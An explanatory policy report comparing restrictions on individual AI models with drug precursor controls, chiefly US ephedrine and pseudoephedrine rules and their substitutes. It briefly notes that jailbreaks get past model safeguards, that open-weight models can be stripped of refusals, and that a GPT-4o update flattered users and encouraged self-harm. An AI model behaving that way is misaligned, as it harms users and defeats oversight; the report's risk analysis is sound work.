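# Restricting one AI model when close substitutes exist: lessons from precursor chemical controls

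## How a restriction can fail or succeed when substitutes exist

AI developers and governments sometimes restrict a single AI model because they expect people to misuse it, for instance to break into computer networks or work on a biological weapon. The developer may keep the model to itself, offer it only to customers it has checked, or withdraw it after release. Other models usually remain available, some of them nearly as good. If people with harmful aims can do the same work with another model the next day, the restriction has burdened ordinary users without improving safety. If the remaining models are worse at the task or harder to get, the restriction may have improved safety.

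Drug policy has a longer record on this problem. States have controlled the chemicals used to make illegal drugs since the end of the 1980s, and drug makers have looked for ways around the controls. Researchers have measured what happened to prices, purity, drug use and hospital admissions.

### The chemicals and why states control them

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 systematic review of that research, sort the chemicals into two kinds. A precursor becomes part of the finished drug, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. An essential chemical is necessary for making the drug but does not end up in it; potassium permanganate, which cocaine makers use, is the standard example. (EU law is looser and uses "drug precursor" for both.)

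Most of these chemicals have far more legal buyers than illegal ones. Acetic anhydride, which heroin makers need, also goes into plastics, textiles, dyes and cigarette filters, and ephedrine goes into cold and allergy medicine. Legal use in the EU alone is 10.6 million tonnes a year, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). Because of these legal uses, states cannot simply prohibit the trade, as the Commission explains. Governments monitor it instead, as Article 12 of the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking requires. In the EU, a company that deals in the most sensitive chemicals needs a licence, may sell only to approved customers and must report suspicious orders.

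Drug makers need the chemicals in bulk, which gives the authorities shipments to look for. EU countries recorded about 2,100 seizures, thefts and stopped shipments in 2023, involving some 541 tonnes. In theory, making a chemical scarcer reduces the supply of the drug, which raises its retail price, lowers consumption and so reduces overdoses. This fails at the first step if drug makers can still get the chemical or can do without it.

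### Three outcomes

A restriction can reduce supply. After US authorities shut down a company involved in diverting methamphetamine precursors in 1995, hospital admissions linked to the drug in California fell by half, but returned to near their old level within 18 months.

A restriction can lead to diversion, in which people obtain the restricted item itself through a false or illegal channel. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) describes a failed attempt, in which authorities used a UN system of advance notices for chemical exports to stop a load of a fentanyl precursor before it reached illegal producers. Many diversion attempts succeed. In 2023, EU countries made about 1,900 seizures of ordinary precursors diverted from legal trade, while companies filed only 324 reports of suspicious transactions.

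A restriction can also lead to substitution, where people switch to a different chemical or method that does the same job, and to displacement, where the business moves to another place or supplier. Criminal networks in Europe regularly swap precursors in response to controls, according to the EU's drugs agency, the EUDA. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in 2009, arrests and hospital-treated poisonings did not fall. Researchers who studied the change suggested that more organised groups had taken over and were buying precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

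Diversion and substitution call for different remedies, and a state can succeed against one while failing against the other. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN body that monitors the drug treaties, judged in its 2021 report on precursors that the control system had been very effective in limiting international diversion. The report also described growing use of unlisted chemicals, including designer precursors, which chemists make to replace controlled precursors while avoiding the law's list. Checks on legal trade cannot catch these, because they have no legal trade to be diverted from. In 2023 designer precursors made up about 90% of the key precursors (those that supply the core of the drug molecule) that EU countries seized.

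European Commission figures show traffickers repeatedly switching between substitutes for one amphetamine precursor. The EU listed a designer substitute in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped sharply. By 2018 a second had appeared. Traffickers expected the EU to list that one too, and had moved to a third by the time the EU listed the second and third in 2020. Listing a chemical can easily take a year, which is longer than it takes to design a new one.

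The same distinction applies to AI. Someone who opens an account with a restricted model under a false identity is diverting it, while someone who uses a competitor's model instead is substituting.

### Closed models, open weights and the ways to restrict them

How much a restriction on an AI model can achieve depends a good deal on who holds its weights, the very large set of numbers that the developer sets through training. If the model is closed, only the developer and its partners hold the weights. Everyone else sends requests to their service, where the operator can monitor use, limit its volume and block accounts. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them.

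Developers train both closed and open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Both kinds of model are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite these safeguards. Open-weight models have a further weakness, described in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), because whoever runs the model can switch off the classifiers and alter the model until its trained refusals are gone.

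A developer or government that wants to limit a model has several options. The most drastic is to withhold it from the public. A milder one is vetted access, in which the developer checks who the customers are and admits only some, much as with a chemical licence. A developer can also keep the model on general sale but block particular uses by training it to refuse them, screening requests or closing the accounts of people who break the rules. It can withdraw the model after release. It can also decline to publish the weights, which keeps all the other options open.

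These options can follow one another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The order matters because publishing the weights is permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

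Still, a model that is free to download can be expensive to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware would take at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, before the cost of servers. Renting machines is often cheaper, and smaller models need much less hardware. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, but they add that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy on to people who could never have removed them themselves.

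### What to compare a restricted model with

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. Misuse capacity is what people with harmful aims can accomplish with all the tools they can get. A restriction improves safety only if it lowers misuse capacity, and making one model completely unavailable may not do that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempting a harmful task has a 10% chance of success without AI, 40% with the restricted model and 35% with the best model they can still get. The restriction lowers their chance of success by 5 percentage points, not the 30 that a comparison with no AI would suggest. If the best remaining model gave only a 15% chance, the restriction would lower it by 25 points.

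A restricted model has to be compared with its substitutes on a specific task, because models that perform alike on average can differ on the task that matters. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. On a general index of ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months, citing the research group Epoch AI. For hacking and other cybersecurity work, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, found a longer lag. On other tasks there may be almost no lag. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites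 a biological-risk test on which the best models, both open-weight and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts. Withholding any one of those models would have made very little difference to a user's results on that test.

The best alternative must also be one the person can use. A rival closed model that reliably refuses the request is no substitute, however capable it is, and neither is an open-weight model that needs hardware the person cannot afford. An open-weight model with weak refusals may be a better substitute than its test scores suggest. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging open-weight models by what a well-resourced user could get from them after modifying them. They also note that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so the most important measurement is often missing.

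A lag of a few months can still be useful because it gives defenders time to act before a capability becomes widely available, for example by repairing vulnerable software. If a restriction only delays misuse, its value depends on what defenders do in that time.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a measure, and its role in decisions about publishing model weights is disputed. If every developer justifies its release by pointing to what others already offer, each increase in risk looks small while the total keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, warns of this build-up. Misuse capacity avoids the problem because it includes everything within reach, not just the latest addition.

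### How researchers measure the effect of a chemical control

Researchers can't assign drug laws to countries at random, so they mostly rely on interrupted time series analysis. Of the 26 studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, 24 used it. Researchers take regular figures, such as monthly hospital admissions, and extend the trend from before the law took effect to estimate what would have happened without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and the extended trend.

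Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation. With time in its last term counted from the date of the law, it reads:

Y<sub>t</sub> = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X<sub>t</sub> + β₃(t − t₀)X<sub>t</sub>

Y<sub>t</sub> is the outcome in month t, t₀ is the month the law took effect, and X<sub>t</sub> is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the existing trend, β₂ is the immediate change in level when the law took effect, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. In the worked example, after Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% below the level expected from the earlier trend.

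The method can go wrong in a few well-known ways. Another event, such as a police operation or a second law, may coincide with the restriction. Giommoni and colleagues rated this a high risk in seven of their 26 studies. Officials may change how they record the figures. Researchers may also look at the data before choosing the shape of effect that fits best, such as a sudden or delayed drop, and so mistake chance fluctuations for an effect. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected shape in advance.

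A comparison series can help show whether a law caused a change. If methamphetamine admissions fall after a law on methamphetamine precursors while heroin admissions stay level, a general change in policing or hospital practice is a less likely explanation. The law must not affect the comparison series, and such a series can be hard to find. The US law of 1989 covered chemicals for methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine, so none of these drugs was a suitable comparison for the others. Marijuana was, because it needs no such chemicals. In California, arrests for the other three drugs fell, but marijuana arrests did not. Comparing neighbouring regions can also mislead, because if producers move next door, the neighbour's figures get worse and the law looks more effective than it was. The statistics of adding a comparison have had little attention, according to *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay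 and Lewsey, 2026), which tested four ways of doing it on simulated data.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the design:

| Measure | Expected effect of a real shortage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retail price | Rises | Imports can hold it down while local production collapses; sellers may dilute the drug instead of charging more |
| Purity | Falls | A new supplier with a better product can push it up |
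| Hospital and treatment admissions | Fall, sometimes after a delay | They count only people who reach care, and a shortage may drive some users to seek treatment |
| Seizures of drugs or laboratories | Fall | They depend on police effort, and small laboratories can close while large producers carry on |

The review includes examples of most of these. US methamphetamine purity rose after Canada restricted precursors in 2003, apparently because Mexican producers filled the gap. In Queensland, Australia, police found more illegal laboratories after 90% of pharmacies had joined a system for recording sales of pseudoephedrine, a close relative of ephedrine. Suggested reasons included changes in police practice. A single indicator is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when price rises and both purity and admissions fall for the targeted drug but not for marijuana. Giommoni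 and colleagues counted 14 of 37 interventions as effective, and several of those show roughly this pattern. None of the studies examines in depth how strictly the authorities enforced each law.

No comparable data series exist for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks, and misuse of a model has no street price to track. The chemical record is useful because the two situations are similar. In both, the restricted item has many legitimate users and a few dangerous ones, a company can refuse to supply it, and the dangerous users want a result and do not much care which chemical or model produces it. Evidence about a chemical control can therefore suggest what to look for when a developer restricts a model, especially what people turned to instead and how much worse it served them.

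## US wholesale controls on ephedrine, 1989 to 1997

Researchers have studied chemical controls most closely in the American methamphetamine market. Of the 26 studies that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, 23 concern methamphetamine and 20 concern the United States. In the early 1990s illegal American laboratories made the drug mainly from ephedrine, and later in the decade increasingly from pseudoephedrine, which can replace it. Both are ingredients of cold and allergy medicine. Between 1989 and 1997 Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) extended controls to these products one type at a time. After each step, methamphetamine makers switched to a type that was still exempt.

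### From bulk powder to cold tablets

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, in force from 1989, required companies that made, imported, exported or distributed listed chemicals to keep records, report suspicious orders and give 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. The act also covered chemicals used to make cocaine and heroin, and the prices of both drugs rose. However, it exempted medicines, so methamphetamine makers who had bought ephedrine in bulk could buy it as tablets instead. They bought millions of tablets, according to the DEA's *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products* (1996).

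Congress closed part of this gap with the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993. From April 1994, the rules for bulk ephedrine also applied to tablets in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient. Sales below a minimum size stayed exempt at first, so a customer could buy some 48,000 tablets at a time without any paperwork. The DEA removed that minimum in November 1994. In August 1995, it began requiring sellers of these tablets to register and shops to keep the tablets behind the counter.

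The DEA advisory *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* (2003) describes a "dramatic change", shortly after April 1994, in the precursors that methamphetamine laboratories used. Makers took up pseudoephedrine medicines and products that mixed ephedrine with another drug, because the 1993 act covered neither. Congress had left out pseudoephedrine because makers rarely used it at the time. It was in use at 22% of the laboratories seized in the first nine months of 1995, and at no less than 28% of those seized in the whole year. The DEA's *Implementation of the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* (1995) reports that several wholesalers had also replaced their ephedrine tablets with mixed products that needed no registration.

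The DEA then wrote a rule to control pseudoephedrine tablets from October 7, 1996, but the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996 declared it "null and void", according to a later DEA notice. The Act instead brought mixed ephedrine products under control in October 1996 and pseudoephedrine medicines in October 1997. Pseudoephedrine, the substitute turning up in more and more laboratories, therefore stayed largely exempt for another year.

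| In force from | Newly controlled | Still exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine | Medicines containing either |
| April 1994 | Large sales of ephedrine-only tablets | Smaller sales of those tablets; mixed ephedrine products; pseudoephedrine medicines |
| November 1994 | Sales of ephedrine-only tablets of any size | Mixed ephedrine products; pseudoephedrine medicines |
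| August 1995 | Registration of sellers | The same products |
| October 1996 | Mixed ephedrine products | Most pseudoephedrine medicines |
| October 1997 | Pseudoephedrine medicines | Blister packs and other small packages |

### What happened to the market

Most of the evidence on these laws comes from James Cunningham and his co-authors. Cunningham and Liu (2003) analyzed monthly methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. They used an ARIMA model, a form of interrupted time series analysis that predicts each month from earlier months and allows for seasonal swings. The team's later papers applied the method to arrests, treatment and purity.

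Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied an enforcement action instead of a law, in which the government cut off large suppliers of precursors in mid-1995. The price of methamphetamine tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and the share of arrested people who tested positive for the drug fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

The table compares the two lines of research using figures that Giommoni and colleagues collected. All are for California except the purity figures for the four legal changes, which cover the continental United States.

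| Event | Hospital admissions | Arrests | Treatment admissions | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 act | −35% | −44% | – | −17 points |
| August 1995 rule | −48% | −51% | −39% | −68 points |
| 1995 supplier closures | −50% | −50% | −35% | −70 points |
| October 1996, first phase | No effect | No effect | – | No effect |
| October 1997, second phase | −53% | −60% | −31% | −29 points |

Admissions also fell in Arizona and Nevada after August 1995, by 71% and 52%. For 1997, the published summaries differ on the size of the effect in the three states. Giommoni and colleagues give 25% to 77%. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) give 38% to 61% in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, an editorial on the first Cunningham and Liu paper.

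The failure of the 1996 rule is easier to explain. Large producers seem to have made little use of the mixed products it covered, and pseudoephedrine was still easy to get. The rule may also have had a small effect that was hard to detect, because the market was still recovering from the 1995 shortage when the rule began.

None of the successful controls kept its full effect. After the 1989 act, purity began to recover in the third year and passed 80% of its old level within five years. After August 1995, hospital admissions stayed down for six months and then began to rise. Dobkin and Nicosia found that the price was back to normal four months after the closures, but purity, arrests, and hospital and treatment admissions took up to 18 months to get close to their old levels. The gap between price and purity suggests that dealers were soon charging the usual price for a much weaker product.

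### Checking against other drugs

The 2003 paper had no comparison series, which is a serious problem for 1989. In August 1989 a Colombian trafficking group murdered the country's leading presidential candidate, and the Colombian and US governments responded with an offensive against cocaine. American drug arrests and seizures reached record levels soon afterwards. Reuter and Caulkins point out that emergency-department cases involving heroin, marijuana and cocaine all fell by about a third over the following year. Methamphetamine admissions in California fell by 35%, so whatever reduced the other cases may account for some or most of that drop.

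Marijuana is the only suitable comparison for the 1989 act, but comparisons with it lead to opposite conclusions depending on the measure. Marijuana arrests held steady in California, while national emergency cases involving marijuana dropped along with those involving other drugs. Deaths also provide no evidence that the act worked. In six cities with good records, methamphetamine deaths rose 9% between 1989 and 1990, while cocaine and heroin deaths fell 26%.

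The comparison for 1995 is much cleaner. National emergency cases involving methamphetamine fell by 31% in the year after the intervention, while those for other drugs rose by 6%. Cunningham and Liu found no change in California arrests for marijuana, heroin or cocaine, or in treatment admissions for alcohol, heroin or cocaine. Dobkin and Nicosia found much the same for hospital admissions, apart from a slight increase for alcohol. Whatever happened in 1995 affected methamphetamine and very little else, and users do not seem to have moved to other drugs in large numbers.

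The evidence for 1997 is mixed. National emergency cases involving methamphetamine fell by 33% and deaths in the six cities fell by 23%, with little change for other drugs. But the price rose by barely 10%, for only one quarter, and treatment admissions did not fall in 1998. The share of arrested people testing positive fell in only one of the five western cities with the highest rates. Reuter and Caulkins concluded that the 1997 effect may have been modest.

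### The August rule or the supplier closures?

The two 1995 rows in the table are nearly identical, and the events behind them were a few months apart. The Cunningham team attributed the collapse to the August 1995 rule, while Dobkin and Nicosia attributed it to the closures. Both studies were probably measuring the same shortage.

The closures were large enough to have produced it. The DEA describes an unnamed mail-order company that bought 191 tonnes of pseudoephedrine and ephedrine between January 1994 and May 1995. After undercover agents bought 20 million tablets from the company, the DEA seized 25 tonnes of material. The date and size fit the action that Dobkin and Nicosia studied.

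The timing also suggests that the closures, rather than the rule, caused the shortage. If the shortage began in about May and the price was back to normal four months later, the price was already recovering when the rule took effect on August 21. The rule did not stop trade immediately, because sellers who applied by October 5 could continue while the DEA considered their applications. It also added no products to the controlled list. The tablets had been controlled since April 1994, and those controls had not produced an obvious shortage at the time. Federal emergency-room data reproduced in Santa Cruz County (1998) show methamphetamine cases still rising in the first half of 1995 and falling only in the second half, when local reports described a shortage in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

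The rule may still have slowed the recovery, which would help explain why purity and admissions took much longer than the price to return to their old levels. States and police were also acting during this period. By June 1995 twelve states had their own ephedrine laws, and eleven of them had made the tablets prescription-only or a controlled substance. Police also kept closing down sellers. In October 1995 they arrested 15 people in southern California over alleged sales of more than 80,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine pills, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *15 People Arrested in Drug Distribution Investigation*.

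Supply from abroad was another factor. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Portland newspaper The Oregonian, reports that authorities blocked or seized about 200 tons of ephedrine abroad in the 18 months to 1995, roughly as much as the mail-order company had bought in a similar period. Monthly admissions figures cannot separate the effects of events this close together. Comparing methamphetamine with other drugs cannot separate them either, because all of these measures were aimed at methamphetamine.

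Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, treats Dobkin and Nicosia's results as support for the Cunningham team's findings on the 1990s. The results support the finding that the market collapsed, and by how much, but not the claim that the August rule caused the collapse. The later review counts the rule and the closures as two of its 14 effective interventions, so it probably counts one shortage twice.

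Reuter and Caulkins found no price increase in 1995 in the federal price series they used, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia found that the price tripled. A spike of under four months, strongest in the West, may have been too short and too local to show up in the federal series.

### Why a few suppliers mattered, and how makers replaced them

Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success of 1995 to "a highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted in Shostack, *It's hard to change a market*). They doubted that the same approach would work as well against cocaine and heroin, whose sources are less centralised.

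The supply of ephedrine was concentrated at every stage. Only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to the Oregonian investigation. In the United States, a handful of distributors sold by the tonne to customers they hardly checked, including industrial-scale laboratories. One laboratory that the DEA seized in October 1995 could make 200 pounds of methamphetamine a month and got its precursor from mail-order tablets. A laboratory of that size could not easily switch to buying from a local pharmacy, although some people tried. One man ordered 10,000 tablets from a chain pharmacy, came back for 50,000 more, and placed orders of up to 100,000 with three other shops, giving each a different reason.

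The recovery happened because makers used more pseudoephedrine and other sellers took over part of the bulk trade. In mid-1995 one retailer was found to have sold 70,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine tablets in eight months. Bulk diversion continued after the 1997 rule. By August 2000, the DEA's nationwide investigation *Operation Mountain Express* had led to the seizure of 10 tonnes of pseudoephedrine tablets.

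Production was also displaced to Mexico, and the clearest sign of this is a change in how people took the drug. *Methamphetamine suppression and route of administration* (Cunningham, Liu and Muramoto, 2008) analysed California treatment records from 1992 to 2004. Snorting, smoking, swallowing and injecting all declined by between 26% and 50% after August 1995, but smoking increased by 40% after the 1996 phase. Mexican methamphetamine was usually smoked, and the researchers interpreted the increase as a sign that Mexican supply was replacing American production. Purity also recovered faster in the Southwest, close to the border. In Hawaii, where users preferred a high-purity form of the drug, the controls of the 1990s had no measurable effect on purity.

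The shift had the unplanned benefit of reducing injection, the most dangerous way to take methamphetamine. Injection was more common with the American product, and its rate was still below its earlier level nine years after the 1995 rule.

### Temporary gains and permanent costs

Reuter and Caulkins argued in 2003 that a control should be judged by all the harm it prevents until the market recovers, rather than by the size of the initial drop. If California's hospital admissions fell by 50% after the closures and then returned to normal in a straight line over 18 months, the total saving was half of 50% of 18 months, or roughly four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a real gain, but it is much smaller than a permanent 50% fall would have been, and it came only once, while the paperwork continues for as long as the rule does.

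Blemings and Scott Cunningham (2024; not James Cunningham) reviewed the later studies in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* and reached a similar view. They judge that the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Methamphetamine makers then found new supplies, but legal buyers of cold medicine still had to follow the rules, and the continuing cost to them may have offset much of the early gain.

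For the wholesale controls of the 1990s, the first half of that verdict is better supported than the second. The DEA tried hard to spare ordinary customers. Its cancelled pseudoephedrine rule would have affected an estimated 750,000 retailers, so the agency exempted them from registration and allowed anyone to buy a 244-day supply without a record. The burden fell mainly on distributors, and sometimes on businesses that posed no apparent risk. The drug company Abbott asked the DEA to exempt ephedrine injections for hospitals. In *Contents of Records and Reports* (1994), the DEA agreed that it knew of no diversion of these products but said the law gave it no power to exempt them, so it let hospitals use their existing patient records instead. Most of the inconvenience to people with colds came later, with limits on pharmacy sales. Giommoni also points out that the effects of precursor controls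 on the legal economy still need study, so the comparison rests on very little measurement of the burden on legal businesses and customers.

Calling the gains temporary may also understate them. Methamphetamine emergency cases rose by 261% between 1991 and 1994. If they would have kept rising without the shortage, the market at the end of 1996 was still smaller than it would otherwise have been, even though it had returned to its early-1995 level. Treatment admissions in California stayed lower for four years after the 1997 phase.

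The market recovered in the longer run. Midgette and Reuter (2024) describe the methamphetamine now sold in the United States as cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s. The controls of that decade may have delayed this outcome by months or a few years, at a time when use was growing fast, but they did not prevent it.

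## Limits on cold medicine in the United States and Mexico since 2004

The federal wholesale controls of the 1990s left methamphetamine makers one easy source of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the small packages of cold medicine sold in shops. A 2000 act lowered the threshold for retail sales from 24 to 9 grams but still exempted blister packs, and the studies of the act found no drop in treatment admissions, laboratory seizures or purity. By the early 2000s many American laboratories made methamphetamine from cold tablets, and in 2004 state legislatures began to regulate pharmacy sales of the tablets.

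### The pharmacy laws of 2004 to 2006

Within about two years, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook, to stop people from getting round the limit with repeated purchases. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act then applied similar rules nationwide. From April 2006 a customer could buy no more than 3.6 grams a day, and from that autumn shops had to check identification, record each sale and store the products securely.

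Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that already had a law with states that did not have one yet. This design, called difference-in-differences, rests on an equation that they fitted to monthly figures for each state:

Y<sub>st</sub> = βOTC<sub>st</sub> + α<sub>s</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>st</sub>

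Y<sub>st</sub> is the outcome in state s and month t, such as the number of laboratories that police discovered. OTC<sub>st</sub> (for "over the counter") is 0 before the state's law and 1 afterwards, and β is the effect of the law. The term α<sub>s</sub> accounts for lasting differences between states, γ<sub>t</sub> accounts for anything that affected all states in the same month, and ε<sub>st</sub> is the remaining random variation. The monthly term matters because the number of laboratories had begun to fall across the country in early 2004, before most of the laws took effect, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have included that fall in the estimated effect of the laws.

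The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, or about five a month in a state that had been finding 14. The number able to make two to eight ounces at a time fell most, by 54%. The number of the largest laboratories fell by 22%, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Weighting each laboratory by what it could produce, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that the laws cut domestic production capacity by 26%. Under other assumptions about laboratory size, the estimate ranged from 17% to 28%.

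Police find only some of the laboratories that exist, so a change in detection could distort these figures. The figures probably understate the effect, because some police forces used the new logbooks to visit people who kept buying cold medicine. In an example from Dobkin and colleagues, if a law halves the number of laboratories while the chance of discovering each one rises by a tenth, the number discovered falls by only 45%.

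Methamphetamine users saw almost no change. A gram cost an average of $49 before the laws, and estimates of the change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the version of the equation. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. The share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive for amphetamines did not change, and neither did drug arrests. The workplace tests are weaker evidence because those data stop in April 2006, too early to follow the states that acted last. The hospital data run to the end of 2007 and also show no change.

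Small laboratories had never supplied most of the market. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories able to make less than ten pounds produced 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed in 2004, while seizures along the Mexican border suggested that imports supplied 53%. If the small laboratories lost a quarter of their output, national supply would fall by less than a tenth, and importers could replace the loss.

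Other studies also found that the laws reduced the number of small laboratories but not methamphetamine use. A study by McBride and others, which Giommoni and colleagues include in their review, found that the number of small laboratories fell by 65% across 32 states once the state and federal rules were both in force. A 2005 Texas law had no effect on treatment admissions. In Oklahoma, where police had been finding many laboratories, the share of emergency patients testing positive for methamphetamine rose by 14% to 19% after the state's 2004 law. Dobkin and colleagues still count the fall in laboratories as a success in itself, because home production leaves toxic waste and can cause fires.

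### Requiring a prescription

Two states went further and made the medicines prescription-only, Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. Oregon's rule had no measurable effect on laboratories, probably because its earlier rules for shops had left few to close. Mississippi still had many laboratories. In *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014) used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in Mississippi without the law. They weighted other states so that their combined figures matched Mississippi's before 2010, then compared those figures with Mississippi's after the law took effect.

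Laboratory seizures fell by 77% in one study and by 50% in a separate analysis by James Cunningham's team, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. Users tend to keep buying when the price rises, so a real shortage should have pushed the price up, as one did in 1995, when it tripled.

Requiring a prescription burdened people with colds more than any earlier control, because they now had to see a doctor before buying a decongestant. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* reports a choice experiment on how much compensation customers would want for such restrictions. Supporters of the Mississippi law could point to fewer fires and less toxic waste, but not to a smaller supply of methamphetamine.

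The US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) reports that methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell from 15,256 in 2010 to 3,036 in 2017, and attributes the decline to the restrictions on chemicals. Competition from Mexican laboratories probably also reduced home production. LAist's *Mexican 'Ice' Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* describes Aurora, Missouri, a town of 8,000 where police used to find a laboratory every month and later found about one a year. Methamphetamine was still the town's main drug problem, but it now came from large Mexican laboratories, in the crystal form that users call ice.

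### How Mexican supply held down the price

Dobkin and colleagues inferred that imports had filled the gap but did not measure them. Freylejer and Orr (2023) measured them in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* and estimated how much higher the price would have been without the imports.

Like Dobkin and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr used the different dates of the state laws, but they also allowed the effect to vary by region. Laboratory seizures fell most in the middle of the United States. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if the laws had simply made production harder everywhere. They attribute it to differences in how easily each region could turn to Mexican supply.

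Nobody records the cost of making methamphetamine in American laboratories, so they built an economic model of illicit production and used it to find the rise in cost that would best account for the changes in laboratory seizures and prices. They estimated that the laws had raised the cost of domestic production by 114% to 190%.

Imports grew at the same time. The Mexican share of the market rose from around 60% to between 75% and 85% in the areas closest to the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away.

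The last step was the counterfactual, the situation that would have existed if one thing had been different. Freylejer and Orr kept the rise in domestic costs but took away suppliers' ability to switch to Mexican methamphetamine. In that imagined market the price more than doubles, because dealers have to pay the higher domestic cost. The contribution of imports is the part of the increase that did not happen:

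share offset by imports = 1 − (price rise with imports ÷ price rise without imports)

As an example with invented prices, suppose a gram costs $50 to make in the United States before the law and $107 afterwards, an increase of 114%. A gram from Mexico costs $70 delivered. Before the law, nobody has a reason to import. Afterwards, the price cannot rise above $70, because at any higher price buyers would choose the Mexican product. The price therefore rises by 40% instead of 114%, so imports offset about 65% of the increase (1 − 40/114).

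Freylejer and Orr estimated that imports from Mexico offset between 62% and 83% of the effect on price. The price still rose, by 30% to 35% near the border and 40% to 55% in the areas farthest from it. The larger rise in distant areas fits the rest of their account, because Mexican imports had to travel farther to get there and did less to hold the price down.

Thirty percent of $49 is about $15 a gram, five times the largest rise that Dobkin and colleagues found in any version of their equation. Their design may explain part of the gap. If one state's law sent its dealers to Mexican suppliers and the extra demand raised prices in every state, the monthly term would absorb the increase and the law would seem to have had no effect on price. Their price data also come from police purchases, which are a rough guide to what users pay. The Freylejer and Orr figures are uncertain too, because they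 depend on how well a model describes costs that no one has observed. Both studies support the main point, that supply moved to Mexico and the move removed most of the benefit for users.

The laws affected American producers as their drafters intended, but the substitute was finished methamphetamine from Mexico, which rules for American pharmacies could not restrict. To affect American users, a control had to restrict the Mexican laboratories' supply of precursors.

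### Mexico's controls of 2005 to 2008

Mexico tightened its controls on pseudoephedrine several times between 2005 and 2008. In 2005 the government judged that the country was importing more than its legal industry needed, and in November it limited imports to match legitimate use. It added rules on distribution in February 2006. In March 2007 the authorities seized more than $200 million in cash in a case against a pharmaceutical company, Unimed Pharm Chem de México, and its head, Zhenli Ye Gon, whom they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine without authorisation. They also filed criminal complaints over falsified import permits. The government made medicines containing pseudoephedrine prescription-only that September, and in July 2008 it banned pseudoephedrine and ephedrine except for purposes such as research.

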